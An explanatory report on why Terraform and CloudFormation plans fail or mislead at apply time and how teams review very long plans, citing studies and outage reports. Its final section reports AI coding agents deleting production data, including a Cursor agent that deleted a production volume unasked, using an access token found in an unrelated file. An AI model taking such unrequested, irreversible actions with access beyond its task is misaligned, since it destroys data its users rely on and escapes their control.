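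## Why do approved plans still fail or surprise at apply time?

A plan can fail even if nothing changes between the review and the apply. Suppose the online shop wants six fixed internet addresses in an AWS region where it has none. The plan ends with "6 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". A colleague approves it and the engineer applies it. By default, AWS allows an account five such addresses per region, so Terraform creates five and reports an error for the sixth.

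Even an up-to-date plan can fail at apply time because the provider predicts only what its developers programmed it to predict. The AWS provider, for example, doesn't check a plan against the account's quotas, so an approved plan can still exceed them.

### Rules that the provider doesn't check

Providers mostly check settings one at a time, but many cloud rules concern combinations of settings. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, a virtual machine and its network card must be in the same region, and two subnets of a network can't have overlapping address ranges. Terraform may not flag a configuration that breaks either rule.

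Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built Zodiac, a program that finds such rules. It collects Terraform projects from GitHub and looks for patterns that nearly all of them follow. It then tests each candidate rule on Azure by deploying one configuration that follows the rule and a similar one that breaks it. If only the first deploys, Zodiac accepts the rule. The researchers found 510 rules for 52 types of object.

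They also recorded how far the rule-breaking configurations got before they failed:

| Where it failed | Share | Example of a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own checks, before any request to Azure | 9.0% | A "Standard" internet address needs a static allocation |
| The comparison with what already exists | 5.8% | Disks on the same machine need different names |
| The request to create the object | 74.9% | Connected networks can't have overlapping address ranges |
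| The wait while Azure built the object | 7.8% | A firewall's subnet can't use delegation, a setting that hands control to another service |
| After the deployment seemed to succeed | 2.4% | A subnet can have only one route table |

These shares describe Zodiac's test cases, not how often engineers meet each failure. The last row is the most worrying for an approver. A route table determines where a subnet's traffic goes. If a configuration attaches two route tables to one subnet, the later one can replace the earlier one without an error, and the mismatch appears only when Terraform compares the result with the configuration.

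Even examples in the Azure provider's documentation broke some of these rules. One example set up a gateway, which receives web traffic and passes it to servers, with a "Basic" internet address where Azure requires a "Standard" one. Changing that word alone would have caused another failure, because Standard addresses can't use the example's "Dynamic" allocation. The example also put a network card in a subnet that the gateway needs to itself. Qiu and colleagues reported four faulty examples, and the provider's developers fixed them all.

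Of the roughly 4,200 public projects Zodiac tested, 85 broke at least one rule. The researchers then searched GitHub for violations of just three rules and found them in more than 200 other projects. Some of these may be exercises that nobody deployed.

### Moving the cloud's checks before the approval

A cloud provider knows its own rules and can check a change against them before anyone approves it. AWS has started to do this in CloudFormation. Its documentation used to leave all the risk of failure with the user, and AWS still warns that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update.

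AWS (2024) first added a check for misspelled or invalid settings at the start of each operation. In November 2025, AWS (2025) added checks during the creation of a change set for invalid settings, names that another object in the account already uses, and storage buckets that the change would delete although they still contain files. AWS's current documentation lists six checks, including one for quotas that would catch the shop's sixth address if CloudFormation managed it. Four of the six run only when someone creates a change set, so a team that updates its stack directly gets fewer warnings.

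*CloudFormation Now Supports Early Validation That Detects Issues Such as Resource Conflicts*, by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, describes a test of the name check. The test added a bucket to one stack using the name of an existing bucket in another stack. CloudFormation marked the change set as failed and prevented its execution.

According to AWS, deleting a bucket that contains files produces only a warning at the planning stage, and the change set can still go ahead. This makes sense because the engineer can empty the bucket first. If she doesn't, AWS refuses to delete it. That failure is useful, since an approver who saw only that the bucket would be deleted may not have known it held files.

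As with any preview, another team can still use up the quota or take the name before the engineer executes the change set.

### When the cloud's answers lag behind its actions

Cloud services store their data on many machines, and a change can take a while to reach all of them. During that time, a service may report that it has created an object and then answer the next request as if the object didn't exist. Engineers call this eventual consistency.

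A HashiCorp support article describes an apply that failed this way while creating a rule for an AWS network firewall. AWS reported that it had created the rule, but the provider found nothing when it looked the rule up to record its settings. Terraform then stopped with the message "Root resource was present, but now absent".

The firewall rule probably exists, but Terraform's state has no record of it. If the engineer applies again, Terraform will try to create the rule a second time, and AWS may reject the duplicate. HashiCorp recommends checking the cloud provider's website for the object and, if it's there, adding it to the state with `terraform import`. A new plan should then show no remaining changes. If the object isn't critical, she can instead delete it by hand and let Terraform create it again.

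The lasting fix is for the provider to repeat the lookup until the object appears. HashiCorp says that some object types have these retries built in and others don't, so the same delay can go unnoticed for one object and stop the apply for another.

### Bugs in the provider

A provider can also do something at apply time that differs from what it predicted in the plan. *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure as Code Updates with LLM Agents* (2025) reports that developers test infrastructure-as-code tools rigorously for first deployments, but that the tools produce many errors when users update existing infrastructure. Cloud infrastructure lasts for years, so most plans that a reviewer reads are for updates.

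One company's in-house Terraform provider managed servers and their custom network addresses. A developer changed a setting that required replacing a server, and the plan showed the server's network address being updated in place. But the provider needed the new server's identifier to determine whether the address also had to be replaced, and that identifier didn't exist yet. Once the cloud assigned it during the apply, the provider changed the update to a replacement, and the run stopped with the "inconsistent final plan" error.

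The developer hadn't run into the bug while the server and its address were in separate configurations, because the identifier was already known when Terraform planned the address.

An apply can also do less than the plan said, because some planned updates turn out to be unnecessary. Spacelift, a company that sells a service for running Terraform, gives the example in *Terraform Plan shows changes that are not applied* (2024) of a plan with four changes that ends with one. (The sample output on the page doesn't match, since it reports one object added and none changed.)

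### Changes that reach beyond their line in the plan

An apply can match its plan exactly and still do something that nobody approved. Lists of permissions are the classic case.

In Google Cloud, people get access to a project through roles such as "viewer". Google's provider has one type of object that adds a single person to a role, `google_project_iam_member`, and another that sets the role's complete list of members, `google_project_iam_binding`. Suppose a colleague has already made the shop's accountant and two auditors viewers through Google's website. An engineer who wants to add Ana picks the type that sets the whole list. Shortened, the plan reads:

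```
  # google_project_iam_binding.viewers will be created
  + resource "google_project_iam_binding" "viewers" {
      + members = [
          + "user:ana@example.com",
        ]
      + role    = "roles/viewer"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

When she applies it, Ana becomes the only viewer, and the accountant and both auditors lose their access. The plan doesn't mention them because Terraform had no record of the old list and treated the new one as a new object. Terraform also finds nothing wrong when it compares the result with the plan, because the role has exactly the members the plan listed.

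A third type, `google_project_iam_policy`, sets the permissions for the entire project, and an engineer who omits herself from the policy can lose her own access. AWS's provider has a similar risk with `aws_iam_policy_attachment`, which controls the full list of users, groups and roles that have a given set of permissions anywhere in the account. Applying it removes those permissions from anyone who got them another way.

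These types are useful to a security team that wants the list in the configuration to be complete. But a reviewer has to know from the type's name that applying a resource marked "will be created" will also remove everyone who isn't on the list.

### After a failed apply

When one change fails, Terraform skips the changes that depend on it, finishes unrelated ones and records what it completed, but it doesn't undo anything. A failed run can leave half-created objects that someone has to clean up by hand. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, gave this as a reason for running their deployment tests on CloudFormation instead, because manual cleanup was impractical for hundreds of tests.

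CloudFormation normally rolls a failed update back to the previous version of the stack. It can do this partly because it postpones most deletions until the rest of the update has succeeded. When Terraform replaces a resource, it deletes the old one first by default, so the old resource may already be gone when an error appears.

After a failure, the engineer usually takes these steps:

1. She reads the error and checks in the cloud which changes really happened.
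2. She brings the state into line, for example by importing an object that exists but isn't recorded.
3. She fixes the cause. For the six addresses, she asks AWS for a higher quota.
4. She makes a new plan, which now reads "1 to add", and has it reviewed.

She can't rerun the saved plan, because the five successful changes updated the state and made the plan stale. She also has to read the new plan carefully, because if an object failed partway through creation, Terraform marks it as "tainted" and plans to delete and recreate it.

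Going back to the old configuration produces another plan rather than a rollback. That plan would delete the five new addresses, and it can fail too.

Some failures force a team to rebuild things that had worked. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a team wants to connect two Azure networks through a tunnel. If the networks' address ranges overlap, the networks and their contents still deploy, and the error appears only when Azure tries to create the tunnel. Azure doesn't allow most direct changes to a network's address range, so the team has to recreate the networks and their contents. In the worst case, this affects 36 of the 52 types of object in the study. Across all the rules, breaking one could mean recreating about seven types of object, and it blocked about six more until someone fixed the problem.

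### Commands that Terraform can't predict

Some configurations ask Terraform to run a program whose effects it can't work out in advance. The older way to do this is a provisioner, a command attached to an object. Suppose the shop has to register each new web server with its payment company:

```
resource "examplecloud_server" "shop" {
  name = "shop"

  provisioner "local-exec" {
    command = "./register-server.sh ${self.address}"
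  }
}
```

The plan shows that Terraform will create a server, but not the script that a provisioner will run. HashiCorp's *Provisioners* explains that Terraform can't model a provisioner's actions because a provisioner could do anything. The plan would be the same whether the script registered a server or deleted the customer database. HashiCorp tells users to try every alternative before using a provisioner.

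By default, a provisioner runs only when Terraform creates the object, so editing its command later produces a plan with no changes. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* also explains that if the command fails, Terraform can't determine how far it got, so it marks the new server as tainted and replaces it on the next apply. If the script had registered the server and then crashed while writing a log, Terraform would still replace the working server.

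A provisioner can also run before Terraform deletes an object, for example to cancel the registration. But it doesn't run if the object is tainted, or if the engineer deletes the server's whole entry from the configuration, because that removes the provisioner too. In both cases the plan shows the same deletion it would show if the cancellation were going to run. HashiCorp's workaround for the second case is to set the number of servers to zero, apply that, and only then remove the entry.

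Terraform 1.14 added a more visible alternative called actions. According to HashiCorp's *Invoke an action*, an action is an operation that a provider's developers have built in, such as running a small program on AWS's Lambda service. The engineer declares the action and the event that triggers it, such as the creation of a server. She can also plan and run an action on its own with the `-invoke` option.

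| | Provisioner | Action |
|---|---|---|
| What it runs | Any command or script | An operation built into the provider |
| What the plan shows | Only the object it belongs to | The action, listed under the object that triggers it |
| Effects of running it | Not shown | Not shown |
| Default if it fails | The apply stops, and the next one replaces the new object | The apply stops, and the object stays |

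With an action, the approver can at least see that something will run. But if the action calls a Lambda function, she has to read the function's code to find out what it does, and someone may have changed that code since she last read it. Actions also aren't recorded in the state, so later plans can't show whether an action's effects are still in place.

Under the default handling of failures, if an action that follows a server's creation fails, the server already exists on the next run. According to HashiCorp, nothing would then trigger the action again, so someone would have to run it by hand. An action that follows updates can also run unexpectedly, because Terraform triggers it when correcting drift. Undoing a colleague's manual change can therefore start an unrelated program.

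### Plans that need more than one round

When one step depends on the effects of an earlier one, Chef's why-run guesses the result and Terraform marks it as unknown. CloudFormation similarly labels changes "Dynamic" when it can't determine them in advance, according to AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*. For instance, if an object will be replaced only under certain conditions, CloudFormation can't tell whether other objects that refer to it will change.

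An unknown value works for an address but not for the number of objects. Suppose the shop adds a load balancer, which spreads visitors over several servers, and the cloud decides how many addresses it gets. The engineer wants one firewall rule per address:

```
resource "examplecloud_firewall_rule" "balancer" {
  count   = length(examplecloud_load_balancer.shop.addresses)
  address = examplecloud_load_balancer.shop.addresses[count.index]
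}
```

If Terraform can't determine whether there will be two rules or five, it can't list them in a plan, so it stops with an error and makes no plan. It does the same if the objects' names depend on an unknown value, because it uses the names to tell the objects apart.

The traditional remedy is to apply in stages. The engineer first runs Terraform with `-target`, which limits the run to the load balancer, and then again for everything else. Many teams split the configuration in two and always apply the parts in order.

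HashiCorp automated this in Terraform Stacks, which deploys several connected configurations together through HCP Terraform. If part of a stack depends on values that are still missing, Terraform plans what it can and defers the rest. Once the apply has supplied those values, Terraform makes another plan for the deferred part.

Staging gives the approver accurate plans, but she has to approve the first before seeing the second. When the firewall rules come up for review, the load balancer is already running and costing money. If she rejects the second plan, she also has to decide what to do with the infrastructure the first one created.

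### How often it happens

The best-known measurements come from studies in which language models wrote the configurations. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 153 tasks, each describing AWS infrastructure, and deployed the CloudFormation templates they wrote in a test account. Of the templates that passed a syntax check, 42.7% failed to deploy.

That check was a linter, which reads the template without contacting AWS. A change set would have caught some of the failures. The most common error, almost 15% of the total, was a template that asked the user for a value, such as the name of a login key, and got none. AWS also needs those values to create a change set. So the share of approved change sets that would fail is probably lower than 42.7%, though the study doesn't show by how much. The models were also old, with Claude 3.7 among the newest.

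Templates written by people have the same problem. To build the tests, the researchers collected existing templates from AWS's documentation and GitHub. The linter accepted 465 of them, but only 200 remained after a trial deployment. Many failed because of something outside the template, such as a missing network or an outdated reference, which no check of the template alone would find.

About a quarter of the models' templates deployed on the first attempt. After up to 25 attempts, with error messages and hints from an engineer, every model had templates that deployed for more than 90% of the tasks. But in a sample of 51 tasks, only about a quarter of the final templates contained all the objects and settings the task called for.

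Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, had models write Terraform configurations for 186 tasks. Each configuration had to pass `terraform validate`, which checks its form, then `terraform plan`, and then a set of written rules for what the task required. With GPT-5.4 and no outside help, 116 configurations succeeded, 28 failed validation, 14 failed planning and 28 broke the task's rules.

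About a fifth of the 144 configurations that produced a plan were for the wrong thing. Some of the rules were unfair because they required names that the task description never mentioned. When Jouini showed GPT-4o the rules, 11 of its last 14 failures of this kind went away.

Jouini never applied the plans, and acknowledges that the three checks aren't a complete deployment test. When GPT-4o could retry after seeing its errors, its validation failures fell from 27 to 8 and its planning failures from 19 to 7, but its rule failures rose from 9 to 14, because some configurations that used to fail early now got far enough to fail a later check. Some of the configurations that passed all three checks would presumably have failed in the same way when applied to a real cloud.

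*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent runs both the plan and the apply in a sandbox and passes the errors back to the agents that write the configuration. With GPT-5, the system scored 74.0 on a set of Terraform tasks, compared with 56.9 without this feedback. The comparison removes the errors from planning and applying together, so it doesn't show how much the apply contributed. Part of the sandbox was also LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on an ordinary computer and can reject a change only for rules that its developers have copied.

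## What do teams do with plans too large to read?

An up-to-date plan that matches the apply exactly still has to be read by someone, and some plans run to thousands of lines.

### Where the length comes from

Terraform plans all the objects in a state together, so a plan's length depends on how many objects the state holds and how many of them an edit changes. If 400 objects take a label from one shared variable, editing that variable produces a plan with 400 entries.

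AI agents may make this problem worse. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied about 349,000 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure code. Pull requests with traces of an agent were about four times larger than those written by people. The study measured the size of the edits, not the plans, and a short edit can produce a long plan.

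Provider upgrades also add entries to a plan. A new version may handle a setting differently, so the plan can list a change for every object of the affected type even though nobody has edited the configuration. Before version 0.14, Terraform's `init` command always installed the newest provider version that the configuration allowed. HashiCorp's *Upgrading to Terraform v0.14* explains that Terraform now records the chosen versions in a lock file, which HashiCorp recommends keeping in version control. A team can then upgrade a provider in a separate pull request, so that the resulting long plan isn't mixed with other work.

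Values that are unknown until apply can take up more space in a plan than the change itself. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, AgustinBettati compared two plans for the same one-setting edit to a database cluster. The provider's old code, built with HashiCorp's original toolkit, produced 12 lines. Its new code, built with the newer toolkit, produced about 80, even after some trimming. Both plans ended with "0 to add, 1 to change, 0 to destroy". By default, when anything on an object changes, the newer toolkit marks every cloud-computed value as "known after apply".

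AgustinBettati asked for a way to hide those lines. One reply explained that a provider's developers can't choose what Terraform displays. They can promise that a value will stay the same, but Terraform then enforces that promise. Another reply called the long plan more correct because the old code had listed values as unchanged without establishing whether they were.

Finally, some differences come back on every run. HashiCorp's support article on unexpected plans gives several causes:

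- The configuration uses a function such as `timestamp()`, which returns a new value each time.
- Two types of object manage the same AWS firewall rules in incompatible ways.
- Terraform's credentials allow it to create an object but not to read it. Some clouds then answer "not found", so Terraform plans to create the object again.

Reviewers get used to skipping these entries, as they do with Argo CD's meaningless differences. GitLab's *Terraform Broken Main* describes a daily job that makes a plan and raises an alert if it isn't empty. One cause it lists is a merged edit that nobody applied. If the plan was empty yesterday, almost everything in today's plan comes from the edit under review.

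### One database among 400 labels

Suppose the online shop has no such job. A colleague merged the edit that encrypts the orders database last week and forgot to apply it. Today an engineer adds a billing label to the shop's 400 other objects. Her plan contains 400 entries like this one, and the database replacement is somewhere among them:

```
  # examplecloud_server.worker[17] will be updated in-place
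  ~ resource "examplecloud_server" "worker" {
        id     = "srv-0917"
      ~ labels = {
          + "team" = "storefront"
            # (2 unchanged elements hidden)
        }
        name   = "worker-17"
        # (9 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }
```

Each entry takes 11 lines, counting the blank line after it, so the plan has about 4,400 lines. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on rating the risk of technical changes at financial institutions, reports that a change request gets an average review of 10 minutes and goes to about four approvers. An approver would have to read more than seven lines a second to finish this plan in 10 minutes.

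A reviewer could read only the last line of the plan, `Plan: 1 to add, 400 to change, 1 to destroy.` If she expected 400 changes and nothing else, the other two numbers should make her stop. The count helps only a reader who knows what to expect. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata recalls that his first clue to a mistake was a long list of objects being created when his infrastructure already existed.

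She could also filter the plan. Terraform can convert a saved plan to JSON, a text format that programs can search, and the program `jq` can then pick out the deletions:

```
terraform show -json tfplan |
  jq -r '.resource_changes[]
         | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))
         | .address'
```

This prints one line, `examplecloud_database.orders`, and she knows at once what to ask her colleague.

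Now suppose one of the 400 updates does more than add a label. Someone has also edited the firewall rule that protects the database, and its entry includes this line:

```
      ~ allowed_from = "10.0.0.0/16" -> "0.0.0.0/0"
```

The rule used to admit only the shop's own network and would now admit the whole internet. Terraform makes this change in place, so the count and the list of deletions look the same.

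| What she reads | Lines | Database replacement | Open firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full listing | About 4,400 | Shown, if she gets that far | Shown, if she gets that far |
| Count by action | 1 | One unnamed deletion | One of 400 changes |
| Deletions only | 1 | Named | Missing |
| Everything except updates that change only labels | About 20 | Shown | Shown |

A filter on deletions would also miss the Google Cloud permission list that removed an accountant and two auditors, since Terraform marked it "will be created". The approach in the last row works better here because it hides only changes the team has decided are harmless, so any change nobody thought of stays visible.

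Even that decision can be wrong. Teams can write access rules in AWS that depend on an object's labels, which AWS calls tags, so a new tag can change who may use the object.

Bhagvanthakur (2026), in *tfdrift*, tested a program that sorts the differences Terraform finds into four severity levels. It rates changes to network access and permissions as critical, changes to tags as low, and anything without a rule as medium. He made 62 changes in an AWS test environment, and reading only the top two levels cut the list to 17. This also dropped one of the eight security changes, a new version of the software that runs a Lambda function, which had no rule and was therefore rated medium. The paper reports that 94% of security changes were kept, but seven out of eight is 87.5%, and eight cases are too few for either figure to mean much. The size of the cut also depends on the mix of changes, and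 34 of the 62 were routine adjustments to the number of servers.

### Shorter displays

Up to version 0.11, plans in HashiCorp's Terraform showed only the settings that would change. Several users told HashiCorp that they had misunderstood plans because they lacked context, and that production outages followed. Version 0.12 therefore showed every setting of each affected object, which readers found overwhelming for objects with many settings.

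Since version 0.14, Terraform has hidden unchanged settings in its plans but always shown an object's `id`, `name` and `tags`, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.14 Adds a New Concise Diff Format to Terraform Plans*. In an ordered list, it also shows up to two unchanged neighbours beside each change.

Some readers then lost information they needed. In *Concise diff makes it harder to understand the effect of this plan*, phowellp6 posted a plan that would replace a table in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis database, because several columns had changed from numbers to text. Terraform had hidden those columns' names because the names themselves weren't changing, so the reader could see that the table would be deleted but not which columns were the reason. Another user had the same problem with AWS permission policies and couldn't tell which statement a change belonged to. Terraform 0.14 had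 a setting that restored the full listing, but it no longer worked for this user in version 1.0.1. The JSON version of the plan still contains everything.

### Smaller states

A team can also split its configuration into parts with separate states, so that each plan covers less. If the orders database has its own state, the label edit produces a plan for the database alone, where the replacement is easy to see. Splitting also prevents Terraform from deleting objects in one part because of a mistake in another.

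Splitting infrastructure across several states makes each plan shorter, but the total reading stays about the same, since 400 labels spread over ten states make ten plans of 40 entries. The team also has to plan and apply connected parts in stages.

Splitting also hides connections between the parts. One configuration can publish a value, such as a network's identifier, as an output that others read. *How to Review AI Generated Terraform Code*, from Scalr, which sells a service for running Terraform, warns that a changed output can break other, unedited configurations. The plan for the network shows the new output but not the servers that depend on it. Those servers appear only in another plan, which somebody else may be reviewing.

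### Summaries in the pull request

Many teams have a program post the plan, or a summary of it, as a comment on the pull request, so reviewers can see it without running Terraform. A summary is quicker to read, but its author chooses what to leave out. According to Scalr, a program that only counts changed objects can miss Terraform's actions, because an action may not change any. Scalr also warns that a summary may omit the one setting that makes a replacement dangerous, and advises reviewers to check the plan itself for anything destructive.

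HashiCorp now offers plan summaries written by a language model. Its Terraform Plan Analyzer sends each plan to a model through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, and the model returns a plain-English description with comments on security and compliance (Truth in IT, 2026).

### A rule that blocks deleting databases

Policy as code moves part of the review into written rules that a program checks against the plan. A common choice is Open Policy Agent, an open-source program whose rules use a language called Rego. This rule reads the same JSON file as the filter above:

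```
package terraform.databases

import rego.v1

deny contains msg if {
  some change in input.resource_changes
  change.type == "examplecloud_database"
  "delete" in change.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be destroyed", [change.address])
}
```

The program checks every change in the plan and adds a message to the `deny` list for any that would delete a database, including by replacing it. The team sets up its pipeline to stop when that list isn't empty. For the plan with 400 labels, the pipeline would stop with the message "examplecloud_database.orders would be destroyed", whether or not a reviewer noticed the deletion.

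The rule doesn't account for what is in the database. It blocks deleting an empty test database just as it blocks deleting the orders database, so somebody has to be able to grant exceptions. That person still has to find out whether the data matters and whether there is a backup, but she has one line to consider instead of 4,400. If most blocked deletions turn out to involve test databases, she may start granting exceptions without checking.

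The rule also covers only the resource type it names. It would allow a plan to delete a server with a database on its own disk, or to delete a storage bucket that holds the database's backups. It would also allow a provisioner that runs a script to empty the database.

Terraform also has a simpler built-in safeguard. It refuses to plan an object's deletion if the object's entry in the configuration includes `prevent_destroy = true`. But an engineer who deletes the whole entry also removes the protection. A team can keep its Rego rules where the author of a change can't edit them, which matters more if the author is an AI agent with access to every file in the project.

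### What reviewers saw before deletions

*How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact* (Xia, 2019) describes accidental deletions at the music-streaming company. The first was of a production cluster of 50 machines, apparently mistaken for a test cluster. Restoring it took three and a quarter hours.

A month later, his team was putting its clusters under Terraform to prevent such accidents. Nobody realized that their review builds, the automated runs that check a pull request, were changing shared state. The team then merged two pull requests in the wrong order and lost a cluster. They tried to recreate it by merging the remaining pull request, which failed for lack of permissions. They granted enough permissions, but not the same ones as before. This changed Terraform's view of the clusters and apparently led to another loss. Customers noticed nothing, because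 Spotify had told its teams to move only part of each service to Kubernetes.

Nothing in the slides suggests that someone read a list of deletions and approved it. Xia's list of good practices includes posting the dry run's output on the pull request, requiring an approving review, and failing any review build whose dry run contains words like "destroy". If Spotify introduced these after the deletions, as seems likely, the people who merged the two pull requests saw only the edited text. (A literal search for "destroy" would stop every Terraform plan, because even a harmless one ends with "0 to destroy". Searching the JSON file avoids this.)

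In another case, a longer or clearer display might not have helped. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2021-05-10* (2021) describes how an engineer ran Terraform's destroy command to remove a test cluster while connected to a different cluster, called Manager. Other teams relied on Manager to make their own infrastructure changes, and the repair took more than four and a half hours. The incident report doesn't include what Terraform displayed before the deletion. By default, the command prints a plan and asks for confirmation. The plan for the wrong cluster would have been the long list of deletions the engineer expected, but with different names.

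In *Effective Disaster Recovery*, Spencer and Kocjan (2022) describe a one-line configuration change that removed all the computing capacity from one of the busiest production clusters at InfluxData, a database company. The summary of their talk doesn't mention what reviewers saw.

The best evidence that people approve plans they have misread is therefore still HashiCorp's explanation for the longer displays in version 0.12, which was that users had misunderstood the changes they were shown and caused outages. HashiCorp doesn't give the number of cases or describe any of them.

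### Language models and long plans

Language models also have trouble with Terraform's plans. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes NSync, an agent that repairs drift. When an engineer has changed something by hand and wants to keep the change, NSync edits the configuration to match.

They compared it with a general-purpose agent that used the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had tools for editing files and running commands. That agent relied heavily on the raw output of `terraform plan`, which filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The agent's software then replaced earlier text with a summary that left out useful details.

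Another problem was that Terraform treats the configuration as correct, so the plan lists the steps that would undo the engineer's change. The agent was supposed to keep that change, but it sometimes concluded that applying the existing configuration would solve the problem, which would have reversed the change.

NSync starts from AWS's log of requests to its services. It discards requests that only read data, has the model label the rest as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something, and removes steps that cancel out, such as creating a server and then deleting it. The agent then edits the configuration and checks its work with a tool called `drift_report`, which runs a comparison like Terraform's but returns only the objects that still differ and where the configuration defines each one. A second tool lists all the edits so far and has the model check whether each one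 was necessary. NSync also keeps notes from successful repairs of the same project.

The researchers tested both agents on 372 cases of drift in five public Terraform projects. An attempt counted as correct if a new plan showed no changes left except bringing new objects under Terraform's management.

| | General-purpose agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 71% | 97% |
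| Text processed per case, in tokens (word fragments) | 690,000 | 470,000 |

In one of the projects, the researchers also ran NSync without `drift_report`. Its success rate over three attempts fell from 98% to 60%, about the same as the general-purpose agent's 57%. The shorter report accounted for most of NSync's improvement over that agent in this project.

Project size alone doesn't explain the general-purpose agent's failures. It succeeded in 72% of cases in the largest project, which had 1,930 objects, and in 64% in a project with 74 objects. The researchers point to how a project is organized, since the agent did best on the one with the simplest structure. Newer models can take in more text than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gap may have narrowed.

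`drift_report` was designed for one task and treats every difference as something to keep, so a reviewer checking whether a change is dangerous would need a different report. NSync's results also don't show how often a model reading a plan would overlook the replaced database among the 400 labels.

Studies of related tasks give only a rough idea of how well automated tools could find the risky changes in a plan. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested ways of predicting which code changes at Amazon's Prime Video would cause trouble. A conventional statistical model scored 0.846 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms. If misses and false alarms were equally common, the model missed about 15% of the risky changes. Language models given only instructions, or instructions and a few examples, had limited success, though Claude Sonnet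 4.5 did 21% better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when given examples. Changes to program code may be harder to judge than a plan, because a plan labels its deletions.

A team that uses a model to summarize its plans could measure how often the summaries miss a dangerous change. It could take a few hundred old plans that turned out to be harmless, insert one dangerous change into a copy of each, and count how many summaries fail to mention it. It would also have to run the original plans through the model to count false alarms, because a model that flagged every plan would have a miss rate of zero.

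## What happened when AI agents ran these tools?

On the night of February 26, 2026, an AI agent running Terraform deleted the servers and database of DataTalks.Club, an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the community and teaches Terraform, was supervising the agent and let it run the command.

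Grigorev published a timeline soon afterwards in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He added details in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, which sells software for handling outages.

### A hundred resources instead of five or six

Grigorev wanted to put a second website on AWS, where Terraform already managed the course platform. Anthropic's Claude Code advised him to give the new site its own Terraform project. He refused, because sharing one private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

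He had also just moved to a new laptop. He thought Terraform's state was in shared storage, but it was in a file on the old machine. Without that file, Terraform planned to build the whole course platform again. Claude reported that the plan would create a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. By then Claude was already applying the plan, because he had started it in a mode that skips its permission prompts. He stopped it, but some duplicate resources already existed.

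A pause between plan and apply would have been enough here, because it would have given him the chance to say no before Terraform started. The plan followed correctly from an empty record, but he could tell from the number alone that something was wrong.

Grigorev then told Claude to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. Claude used AWS's command-line program to work out which objects were new and began deleting them. That program doesn't produce a plan, so any list had to come from Claude, and nothing limited the deletions to the items on it. Terraform could have worked better here. Its new state should have recorded only what the mistaken apply had created, so a plan to destroy everything in that state would have listed only the duplicates.

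Meanwhile he copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed Claude to it so that Claude could compare the old objects with the new ones. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the temporary state with the production state. Grigorev didn't notice. Some duplicates were hard to delete one by one, so Claude proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev thought this was sensible and let it go ahead. Terraform deleted everything listed in the production state, including the production database, the network and the load balancers.

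This time he could have checked first. Claude had named the command before running it, and `terraform plan -destroy` would have listed the resources to be deleted, but he didn't run that plan. His timeline describes the command as auto-approved, so Terraform didn't prompt him for confirmation either.

Reading the plan might not have alerted Grigorev to the mistake. The duplicates came from the same configuration as the originals, so both would have appeared under the same names, with different identifiers. He was also expecting a list of deletions, as was the Ministry of Justice engineer who destroyed the wrong cluster in 2021. But Claude had already removed some of the duplicates, so a plan to delete the entire platform would have been longer than it should have been. Grigorev might have noticed this, since he had caught one wrong total that evening.

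If he had saved a destroy plan before the archive arrived, Terraform would have refused to apply it afterwards, because the temporary and production states had different lineages. That would have protected him even if he had misread the plan.

Grigorev's two accounts differ only in how Claude proposed the destroy command, which it announces in his post and suggests in the interview. In both, he saw the proposal, thought it made sense and didn't object. He doesn't blame Claude for what happened. Some retellings instead describe an agent that defied its orders. Blaze Media's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data* quotes Claude's announcement of the command but leaves out that Grigorev went along with it.

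Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 AM, but AWS had deleted those backups along with the database. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS's staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his account. They took 24 hours to make it available. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Since then, he has reviewed every plan and run every Terraform command himself.

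### PocketOS, where there was no plan to read

Two months later, on April 24, an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, and no tool had computed a plan beforehand. The data belonged to customers of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes the deletion from the point of view of the company's founder.

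PocketOS kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment when it ran into a login that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk space that holds a database's files. It used an access token, a password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deleting production volumes.

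The agent's request to Railway contained the name of the operation and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. It didn't show whether the volume was for staging or production, or that a business depended on it. If Cursor had put that request in an approval prompt, the reviewer would have had to look up the identifier before answering.

Railway's website had something close to a plan. Edits to a project collect there as "staged changes", which the user reviews before deploying. But the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, the interface for programs, which carried out deletions immediately.

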